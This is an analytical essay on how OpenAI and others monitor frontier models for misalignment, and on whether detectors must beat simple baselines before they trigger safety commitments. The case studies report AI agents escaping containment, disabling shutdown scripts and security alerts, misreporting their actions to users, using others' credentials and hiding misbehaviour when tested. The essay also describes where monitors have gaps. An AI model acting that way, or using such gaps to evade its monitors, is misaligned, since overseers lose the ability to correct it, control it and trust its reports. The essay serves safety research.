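In October, OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) divided the system into four layers. The news sites Diario TI, in *OpenAI* (2026), and NDTV Profit, in *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*, describe them as follows:

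| Layer | Detector | What it examines |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Activation probes | The model's activations |
| 1 | Prompted classifier | Recent conversation, written reasoning and use of tools |
| 2 | Investigating agent | The monitored agent's whole history; it can also run code to check evidence |
| 3 | Automated investigation, for sensitive work only | The transcript together with network logs and other records |

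OpenAI has tuned the probes to catch as many cases as possible and accepts more false alarms. This is reasonable for a first stage, where a false alarm only leads to a second check. According to Diario TI, OpenAI is still testing whether the probes detect unfamiliar kinds of misalignment, so it also sends the prompted classifier a random 5% of the traffic that the probes did not flag.

The random sample adds little protection. If the probes catch 80 of 100 real cases, the sample will contain about one of the other 20. It is more useful for measurement, because each real case in the sample represents about 20 that the probes missed. OpenAI could use it to estimate the probes' catch rate on real traffic, which tests on model organisms cannot provide. But an estimate from only one or two cases would be very rough, and it would leave out any cases the later layers also missed.

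NDTV Profit reports that OpenAI skips the probes for reinforcement learning runs of its most advanced models and for internal use of its coding agent, Codex, and sends this traffic straight to the prompted classifier, which uses more compute. The report gives the probes' sensitivity as the reason. This may mean that the probes would flag most of this traffic anyway, in which case they would save little compute.

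The published results are for the system as a whole. OpenAI replayed the Hugging Face incident with its current monitors, which alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped. In the real incident, the agents did not breach Hugging Face until more than 30 hours after that point. Diario TI notes that this is the company's own reconstruction and that nobody has published an independent check. The original evaluation ran without these monitors, so the replay compares monitoring with no monitoring.

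In a live case from September, a model in training found a way to reach the internet from an environment that was supposed to be isolated. The monitors flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. If such training runs were already skipping the probes by then, the prompted classifier caught this case without them. Diario TI notes that OpenAI's post gives no numerical detection rates, so outsiders cannot tell how many cases the probes find or miss.

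OpenAI compared different language models as monitors, using recorded incidents, simulated attacks and synthetic transcripts. GPT-5.6 Sol detected significantly more cases than Terra and Luna, two other models of the same generation. But OpenAI had optimised the monitoring prompt for Sol, and acknowledges that this explains part of the advantage. Kantamneni and colleagues had warned against this kind of unequal tuning.

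False alarms are also why OpenAI does not run round-the-clock alerts for every workload, even though a flagged case must pass at least two further reviews before the system alerts a person.

For outside customers, OpenAI runs a version of the system on its most capable models. This version can pause a conversation but does not routinely send flagged cases to OpenAI's human reviewers.

### Commitments about capabilities

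OpenAI's main if-then commitments are in its Preparedness Framework. A model that reaches "High" capability must have sufficient safeguards before OpenAI deploys it, and one that reaches "Critical" capability also needs them during development (OpenAI, *Our updated Preparedness Framework*, 2025). The thresholds apply in three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement.

In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra became the first model that OpenAI designated as Critical. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* says that with the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown security flaws and develop ways to exploit them in many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step. The designation requires stronger safeguards and, like Karnofsky's tripwires, depends on findings about what the model can do rather than what goes on inside it.

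A detector of hidden misbehaviour would be more relevant to two of the framework's "research categories", sandbagging (deliberately underperforming) and undermining safeguards. OpenAI listed these as possible sources of severe harm that did not yet meet its criteria for tracking. One of the five criteria is that the risk must be measurable. A well-tested detector could help a category meet that criterion, but OpenAI would still need to set a threshold.

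OpenAI's separate *Frontier Governance Framework* covers the company's duties under a California law on frontier AI and the EU's AI Act. It applies to models that OpenAI has released and, in some cases, to models used only inside the company, where the concern is that a model might get around oversight.

### Decisions about behaviour

In 2026 OpenAI also held back models because of how they behaved. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that employees trying out a model trained for very long tasks saw failures that pre-deployment tests had missed. The company paused access, wrote new tests based on those failures, added monitoring of whole sequences of actions, and then restored limited access.

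In September, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, quotes a Wall Street Journal interview with Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems. She said the model had done worse than its predecessor on alignment tests, was not always honest with users about what it had done, and went ahead with tasks without asking permission. A tester can check for both of these behaviors by comparing the model's statements to users with a record of its actions, without reading activations.

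OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, says that a model now needs a safety review before it can move from research to internal use, or from internal use to release. OpenAI also requires stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training. An internal advisory group may review these decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them.

OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, published in December, names three sources of such evidence: fixed sets of tests, observation of models in training and real use, and auditing agents that search for ways to make a model misbehave. Interpretability is not one of them. The GPT-6.2 system card tests that the post describes also measure behaviour, such as whether an agent bypasses an explicit refusal or exposes sensitive data. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, by comparison, included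 findings about features related to concealment.

About a year and a half earlier, OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) had suggested a larger role for interpretability, saying that work on the misaligned persona latent could lead to an early warning system for misalignment during training. The December post describes a kind of early warning, in which OpenAI tracks how many misalignment flags a model sets off during training and uses them to help decide whether to continue, change or pause the run. But if frontier training runs still skip the activation probes, these flags come from language models that read the transcripts.

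### The 30-minute rule

One OpenAI rule connects an activation detector to a required action. Under the procedure, announced in August, a likely violation of a critical security boundary triggers a top-priority alert to the safety, security and research teams. If the teams cannot conclusively determine within 30 minutes that the flag is a false positive, they are expected to pause the activity.

This puts the burden of proof on the people who want to continue, since a doubtful alarm leads to a pause. Automated investigators examine what the model did and whatever reasoning is available before raising an alarm. A suspicious pattern in the activations can start an investigation, but it is not enough for a pause. If a sensitive probe could raise alarms directly, the rule would be very disruptive. The pause is also limited to the activity in question and is far less disruptive than cancelling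 a release.

By October, some critical alerts could pause a workload automatically, according to NDTV Profit. Diario TI reports that OpenAI was still working on a safeguard to pause the activity if nobody dismissed a critical alert within 30 minutes.

The rule also depends on what the teams count as a false positive. In a case that OpenAI disclosed, a user told an agent not to send Slack messages. The agent took this to include monitoring notifications and disabled the security alerts. An alarm would be correct if the detector is meant to find agents that disable oversight, but a false positive if it is meant to find agents that try to deceive their overseers. Developers have to decide how to label such cases before they can count a detector's errors.

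### Safety cases and tests of the detectors

OpenAI's guidelines for reinforcement learning, published on 29 September, come closer to making the model's awareness a trigger. They recommend monitoring that misses few cases and can automatically pause a training run, but they do not cover internal use or release. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The Indian Express, in *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, reports that OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges how hard it is to make them as rigorous for AI as they are in aviation or nuclear power.

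They also recommend tracking whether models recognise that they are being tested, with thresholds for blocking. Such a threshold means little until the developer names the detector. In seven of Anthropic's evaluations, the recognition rate measured with Natural Language Autoencoders would have crossed a 5% threshold, while a search of the visible text for mentions of a test would have found none.

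OpenAI's August post requires monitoring for all tool-using training and evaluation of models at least as capable as Sol. But it doesn't require the activation classifiers to meet a set catch rate or false-positive rate, or to beat a simpler method. According to the October post, OpenAI tests the monitoring system on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, and audits current internal traffic. These checks can find weaknesses, but they don't set a pass mark in advance.

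OpenAI has compared the results of its behavioural tests with how models behave in production. Models with high rates of "metagaming", which involves reasoning about what a test is meant to measure, respected warnings more often in production than in similar test cases. OpenAI found this somewhat surprising, since one might expect a model to behave better when it detects that it is being tested. Models that scored better on the test still tended to do better in production, so the test was useful for comparing models even though it did not accurately predict how often they would misbehave.

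OpenAI plans to make its auditing agents a core source of evidence for safety cases. The agents have already found models using other people's credentials and fabricating replacement records without telling the user. When an audit exposes a gap in the fixed tests, OpenAI validates the finding and writes a new test for it. But such agents also need checking. *AI Safety at the Frontier* summarises research in which audits before deployment caught overt saboteurs, but automated agents working alone missed subtle sabotage and people had to read the transcripts.

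## Whether beating a baseline should be a condition for triggering a commitment

OpenAI's published rules do not require its detectors to beat a simpler method. Most of the researchers who compared detectors with baselines proposed the comparison only as a standard for research, where overrating a detector wastes time and money. The stakes are higher when a detector can trigger a safety commitment. A false alarm could make a developer cancel a release unnecessarily, and a missed or dismissed alarm could lead it to release a dangerous model.

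In principle, whether to act on an alarm doesn't depend on how any other detector performs. If acting costs C, ignoring a real danger costs L, and p is the probability that the danger is real given the alarm, acting is worthwhile when

p × L > C

If L is 20 times C, for example, the developer should act whenever p is above 5%. Baselines matter because the developer has to estimate p from tests. Comparing the detector with a baseline can show that the tests were too easy, or that a simpler detector would catch more cases with the same number of false alarms.

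### Reasons to require it

Evidence should at least survive an obvious check before it justifies a drastic action. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes an experiment in which Gemini 2.5 Pro solved maths problems in a computer terminal. Before the model had finished them all, a message told it that asking for the next one would trigger a shutdown. The model sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even when explicitly asked to allow the shutdown. The researchers started with the simplest method, reading the model's written reasoning. The model seemed confused about which instruction had priority, and once the prompt said that shutdown took absolute precedence, it always complied. A developer who had promised to pause at the first sign of self-preservation would have paused because of an ambiguous prompt.

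However, the researchers were checking a finding there, not a detector. A probe that beat every baseline might have flagged the same transcripts. A commitment therefore needs a check on the detector before anyone relies on it and a check on each serious alarm.

Checks also take time, and a demanding standard could delay the response to a real danger. The standard should therefore be stricter for more disruptive actions. A weak alarm is enough to justify opening an investigation or pausing a single activity, but not cancelling a release. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) says that in policy, interpretability should make monitoring and mitigation cheaper than blunt measures such as pausing deployment. The paper does not say what should trigger a commitment, but a detector that caused frequent needless pauses would work against that aim.

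The second reason is that promising SAE results have repeatedly shrunk or vanished when researchers tried a stronger baseline, such as a probe that could also use the whole prompt. Orgad and colleagues call it "grading on a curve" to compare interpretability methods only with one another. They want researchers to include ordinary methods such as prompting and fine-tuning in the comparison, and to count only what a new method adds beyond those.

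*From Correlation to Cause* (2026) shows how easily a paper can overlook a strong baseline. It compares an SAE-based monitor with a hand-written sentence parser. The parser raised no false alarms, while the SAE monitor raised some, and its false-positive rate roughly doubled each time the test data changed. Requiring both monitors to fire caught every positive case without false alarms, and the paper calls this combination strictly better than either monitor alone. But the combination can only catch cases the parser also catches, so the parser must have caught every positive case by itself, and the SAE monitor added nothing on this test.

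This record is weaker evidence against any particular new detector because, as Smith and colleagues point out, it is not yet clear which tasks suit SAEs. Researchers have also improved SAE results with more work, as in steering on AxBench, so a detector that loses to a baseline should be eligible for retesting.

The third reason is that a developer can still have a trigger if its detector fails the requirement. If a probe catches more deception than that detector with the same number of false alarms, the commitment can name the probe instead. The chosen detector must also meet a minimum catch rate, because the best of several poor detectors may still be too poor to use. The commitment should name the property to be detected and the test that selects the detector, so that the developer cannot switch to a detector that rarely fires or change detectors because of an unwelcome alarm.

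### Known and unknown concepts

*Position* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2025) makes the best-developed objection. It argues that SAEs have lost to baselines only on tasks where the researcher names a concept in advance, such as detecting whether a text mentions dogs or making a model less sycophantic. SAEs have done well on tasks where the goal is to find the concepts, such as learning which ones make people click on a headline.

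Movva and other researchers had tried the headline task by training an SAE on numerical representations of headlines, keeping the latents that predicted how many readers a headline attracted, and having a language model describe them. More of the resulting hypotheses were statistically significant than with prompting, topic models or counts of word sequences, and raters found them more helpful. Peng and colleagues' other main example is an Anthropic study of how a model writes rhymes. After the model finished a line ending in "grab it", a latent for "rabbit" was active before the next line began. This suggested that the model plans its rhymes ahead, and further experiments supported this. Few researchers would have thought to train a probe for "rabbit" at that point in the text.

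Peng and colleagues attribute the SAE probes' underperformance to the information that SAEs discard. This explanation is incomplete, because discarding irrelevant detail can help a classifier trained on few examples. Peng and colleagues do not rule out that SAEs will also become useful for known concepts.

Even if Peng and colleagues are right, their argument is compatible with a baseline requirement. A commitment has to state what will trigger it, so the concept is known by the time the commitment applies. Peng and colleagues point out that once an SAE has suggested a concept, researchers can label the data for it directly and no longer need the activations. The labelling will reveal any examples of the concept that the latent missed, whereas in detection those misses directly harm the result. A developer could therefore use an SAE to discover a problem, then choose the detector for that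 problem by comparing it with baselines.

Discovery tasks, such as finding out how two models differ without knowing what to look for, also have simple baselines. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reported that an SAE found bigger differences than two methods based on language models, and at a lower cost. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison with improved versions of both approaches. In its baseline, a language model lists the differences between each pair of answers, a program groups similar differences, and the language model summarises each group. The SAE method runs the answers through a separate "reader" model and looks for latents that are active more often on one model's answers.

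Kempf and colleagues generated hypotheses from answers to 1,000 prompts from real users and tested them on 500 other prompts. The SAE and language-model methods were about equally accurate, and their hypotheses applied about equally often. The SAE method tended to pick up details. When comparing two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, it reported more vertical bars and hyphens, while the language-model method reported more tables. The share of answers with tables had risen from 0.7% to 13.9%. In another pair, only the language-model method detected that the average answer had shrunk from 496 tokens to 68.

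The choice of score may have contributed to the earlier advantage for SAEs. Kempf and colleagues warn that the difference in frequency, which the earlier paper used, mixes two things. Suppose a hypothesis applies to a share f of prompts and picks the right model in a share a of those. Its right answers minus its wrong ones, as a share of all prompts, are

f(2a − 1)

One hypothesis about harmful advice applied to only 3.4% of prompts but was always right, so it scored 0.034. A hypothesis that applied to every prompt and was right 51.7% of the time would get the same score, though it would be nearly useless for telling the models apart.

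A tie is better for SAEs than their losses on known concepts, so the study partly supports Peng and colleagues. But neither method discovered that one model had learned to assume its user was a woman, because the assumption did not show in the model's answers to these prompts. Kempf and colleagues think access to the model's internals might have revealed it. Their SAE was given only the text of the answers, so the study does not show how well an SAE on the audited model's own activations would have done.

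### Missing labels, different errors and single findings

Another objection is that a probe needs labelled examples, and there may be none for the behaviour that worries a developer most. But without them, the developer can't measure how much deception any detector misses, even one trained without labels. The developer can still count how often the detector fires on ordinary runs, which approximates its false alarm rate if nearly all of those runs are honest. Such a detector may be good enough to start an investigation, but it is not ready to trigger a disruptive action on its own.

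Some baselines also need few labels or none. A prompted classifier needs only a description of the property, and a single pair of contrasting prompts can give a direction in the activations. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* gives an example from Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The measured rate of misaligned behaviour had unexpectedly fallen to 0%, but the model had mainly become better at recognising tests. When the researchers subtracted a direction for test awareness from the activations, the rate rose to about 8%. The best direction came from one pair of prompts, and SAEs did no better. This was steering rather than detection, but it shows that a simple baseline can be strong even when labels are lacking.

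The next objection is that a weaker detector may catch what a stronger one misses. *Constitutional Classifiers++* supports this. Anthropic's text classifier improved far more when combined with the activation probe than with a second text classifier, because the probe's predictions complemented its own. The researchers used the test set to choose each detector's weight, which probably made all the combinations look somewhat better than they were.

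However, a weaker detector is not always useful just because it makes different errors. *How Effective Are NPM Malicious Package Detectors?* (2026) tested tools that look for malware in npm, a public collection of JavaScript code. Adding Packj_static to a better tool, GuardDog, caught 665 more malicious packages but also flagged 6,015 harmless ones. Only one in ten of the extra alarms was correct, and the share of correct alarms overall fell from 97% to 50%. This objection therefore justifies measuring what a weaker detector adds, but not accepting the detector only because its errors are different.

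A detector can lose to a baseline and still be right about a particular model. According to Google DeepMind, researchers who claim to have a better method have to compare it with baselines, but those who claim to understand something about a model mainly need to make and test predictions that could fail. Lamsiyah and colleagues likewise want a baseline comparison for a claim that a latent predicts something, but in their scheme the strongest evidence for a claim about what the latent means comes from hard negatives and counterexamples.

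If a detector that has not beaten the baseline finds something alarming, researchers could therefore look for evidence that does not depend on the detector, such as a log of the model's actions, and that evidence could also trigger the commitment. Similarly, in its research, Google DeepMind considers a latent's plausible description and apparent causal role weaker evidence than showing that a direction made from prompts about testing increases blackmail, a result that can be stated without any interpretability terms.

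This approach works only if the deception leaves some trace outside the activations. Otherwise, the developer has only the detector to rely on, and its record on known cases matters most.

### Three possible rules

The strictest rule would require a new detector to beat the best simple baseline by catching more deception at the same false-positive rate. This rule is easy to understand and suits a developer who can run only one detector. But it would reject a useful second detector that does slightly worse overall. It is also almost impossible to pass when the baseline is nearly perfect, as the linear probe was on harmful intent at Google DeepMind, though in that case there is little need for another detector.

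A more lenient rule would accept a detector that matches the baseline while making different errors. This is close to the standard Smith and colleagues set for their own SAE work: "ideally beating the baseline, but even just coming close while being non-trivially different". They used it to decide whether SAEs deserved further refinement, where leniency makes sense because an immature technique may improve. A commitment, however, relies on the detector as it is now, and the npm tools also show that being different is not enough.

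This rule also requires a surprising amount of data, and more when the detectors disagree more often. Suppose two equally good detectors disagree on half of the deceptive runs. A developer would need about 300 deceptive runs to have an 80% chance of showing that the new detector is no more than 10 percentage points worse. If the detectors disagreed on a quarter of the runs, the developer would need about 150.

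The third rule would require incremental value. Let D(F) be the largest number of deceptive runs that a set of detectors can catch with at most F false alarms. The value of adding a new detector is then

V(F) = D_with new detector(F) − D_without it(F)

This rule is similar to the quiver test, but uses a fixed number of false alarms instead of AUROC. It measures what the developer would gain, so it is the most suitable rule for deciding whether to add a detector to a monitoring system. A detector that is worse than the probe can pass, but only if it improves the whole system.

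Keeping F fixed is essential. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) explains that when any one of several detectors can raise the alarm, the combined false-positive rate is at least that of the worst detector and at most the sum of all the rates. If the detectors have rates φ₁, φ₂ and so on, and their false alarms are independent, the combined rate is

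1 − (1 − φ₁)(1 − φ₂)…

In the paper's test, the best single classifier caught 46 of 49 cases, the best pair caught 48, and adding a third caught no more. The researchers did not tighten the thresholds as they added classifiers, so they describe the results as an upper bound. A developer with two detectors can keep the combined false-alarm rate below 1% by setting each detector's rate to 0.5%. This works whether or not their false alarms overlap, but each detector will miss more cases.

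### Twenty deceptive runs

An invented example shows how the rules differ. A developer has 20 runs in which a model deceived its testers and 2,000 honest ones. The developer sets a linear probe and an SAE method to a false-positive rate of 1%, so each raises 20 false alarms. The probe catches 16 of the deceptive runs and the SAE method catches 12:

| | SAE method catches | SAE method misses | Total |
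|---|---|---|---|
| Probe catches | 9 | 7 | 16 |
| Probe misses | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Total | 12 | 8 | 20 |

The SAE method catches three of the four runs that the probe missed. Together they catch 19, so the SAE method seems to add three. But the two detectors together may raise up to 40 false alarms, and the probe alone would also catch more if the developer allowed it 40. Suppose it then catches 18:

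| Alarm condition | Deceptive runs caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Probe at 1% | 16 | 20 |
| SAE method at 1% | 12 | 20 |
| Either one fires | 19 | 20 to 40 |
| Probe at 2% | 18 | 40 |
| Both fire | 9 | 0 to 20 |

With 40 false alarms allowed, the SAE method adds only one run. If the two detectors' false alarms are independent, together they produce about 39.8, so the comparison at 40 is the right one. If both detectors flag the same 20 honest runs, the combination has only 20 false alarms, and the gain is three runs. The developer therefore has to count how many false alarms the detectors share.

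Twenty deceptive runs are also too few to rank the detectors. The exact McNemar test, which compares two detectors on the same cases, considers only the cases where they disagree. Here, the probe alone was right in seven and the SAE method alone in three. If the detectors were equally good, each disagreement would be like a coin toss, and the probability of a split at least this uneven would be

p = 2 × (1 + 10 + 45 + 120) / 2¹⁰ ≈ 0.34

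This p means that equally good detectors would produce a split at least this uneven about a third of the time. It is different from the p in the earlier formula, which is the probability of danger. With ten disagreements, only a split of 9 to 1 or 10 to 0 would give a p below the usual limit of 0.05. If the same pattern continued in 60 deceptive runs, the split would be 21 to 9 and p would be 0.043. The developer would need about 100 deceptive runs for a roughly 80% chance of a significant result. For the one extra run that the SAE method adds at 40 false alarms, the same test gives a p of 1.

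The outcome can therefore depend on how the rule treats a difference that isn't statistically significant. The SAE method, which caught four fewer runs than the baseline, fails if the rule requires a new detector to be significantly better but passes if the rule only requires it not to be significantly worse. In a test this small, nearly any new detector would fail the first version and nearly any reasonable one would pass the second.

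The example also shows that a detector can lose the comparison and still give useful alarms. A deceptive run is 80 times as likely as an honest one to set off the probe (80% against 1%), and 60 times as likely to set off the SAE method. If one run in 1,000 is deceptive, an alarm from the probe has a 7.4% chance of being correct and one from the SAE method has a 5.7% chance. Both are above the 5% at which acting was worthwhile in the first example. But the test included only 20 deceptive runs, so the SAE method's true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 36% to 81%, and at the lower end its alarms would have less than a 5% chance of being correct.

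Requiring both detectors to fire would make each alarm much more convincing, provided that their false alarms rarely coincide. In the npm study, packages flagged by both Packj_static and another tool, IntelGuard, were almost always malware. In the invented example, however, requiring both would miss 11 of the 20 deceptive runs. A developer could investigate when either detector fires and reserve the more drastic action for when both do. The developer would also need to compare the two-detector rule with the probe alone at a stricter threshold, which might catch more than nine deceptive runs with equally few false alarms.

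### What a written rule has to fix

If the developer can settle the details after seeing the results, almost any detector can pass. A written rule therefore has to fix at least eight things in advance. The terms on the right are invented examples.

| What to fix | Example of a term |
|---|---|
| Task | Detect agents that lie to a reviewer about what they did |
| Baseline and its tuning | A linear probe and a prompted classifier, with the same data and the same tuning budget as the new detector |
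| Labels | Two people label each run from its logs, without seeing any detector's score |
| False-alarm budget | At most 20 false alarms in 2,000 honest runs, for all detectors together |
| Shifted test data | Half of the test runs come from tasks and models that are absent from the training data |
| Sample size | At least 100 deceptive runs |
| Who runs the test | An outside evaluator who keeps the test runs secret |
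| When to repeat it | Before each release, and whenever the model or a detector changes |

The choice of task can decide the result. *Position*, a genomics paper by Zhou, Huang and Li (2026), tested five interpretability methods on models that predict where certain proteins bind to DNA. For the protein CTCF, which binds to a long, distinctive pattern, all five methods did reasonably well at locating the true binding site on one of the models. For two other proteins, SP1 and TBP, they almost always failed, so a researcher who wanted a favourable result could have tested only CTCF.

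Selective reporting is common in that field. Zhou and colleagues had a language model extract information from 3,575 papers and checked 100 of them by hand. They found that 86% used only one interpretability method and that most reported just one to three successes, typically without saying how many other cases the researchers had examined. They call for validation modelled on clinical trials, with rigorous design and reporting of failures. For a safety commitment, this would mean that the developer publishes every test of a detector, including those the detector fails.

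The labels need to match the behaviour the commitment is about. Google DeepMind warns that a lie detector that recognises only explicit admissions, such as a model writing that it should lie, could score perfectly on a benchmark and still miss strategic deception. The rule also has to specify how disputed cases are handled. If the evaluator drops every run on which the labellers disagree, the remaining runs may be easier than those the detector will be used on.

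Shifted data can change the value of an alarm as well as the ranking. In *From Correlation to Cause*, the SAE monitor's false-positive rate roughly doubled. If the rate for the SAE method in the invented example doubled from 1% to 2%, a deceptive run would be only 30 times as likely as an honest one to set off an alarm. The chance that an alarm is correct would fall from 5.7% to 2.9%, and acting on a single alarm would no longer be worthwhile. The evaluator should therefore set the thresholds before seeing the shifted data and count the false alarms on that data separately.

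The developer has a conflict of interest in running the test, because a detector that fails may give it one less reason to delay a release. An outside evaluator reduces this problem but needs access to the model's activations, which developers of closed models rarely give. If the evaluator can't get access, the developer could run the detectors and send the evaluator the scores, while the evaluator keeps the labels secret until the scores are final.

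A detector can also become outdated. A probe trained on one model's activations may not work on the next model, and a new baseline may outperform the detector named in the commitment. The rule therefore has to specify what happens if the detector fails a repeat test. If the commitment simply lapsed, a developer could escape it by letting the detector get worse. The old trigger could instead stay in force until another detector passes, or behavioural evidence alone could trigger the commitment in the meantime.
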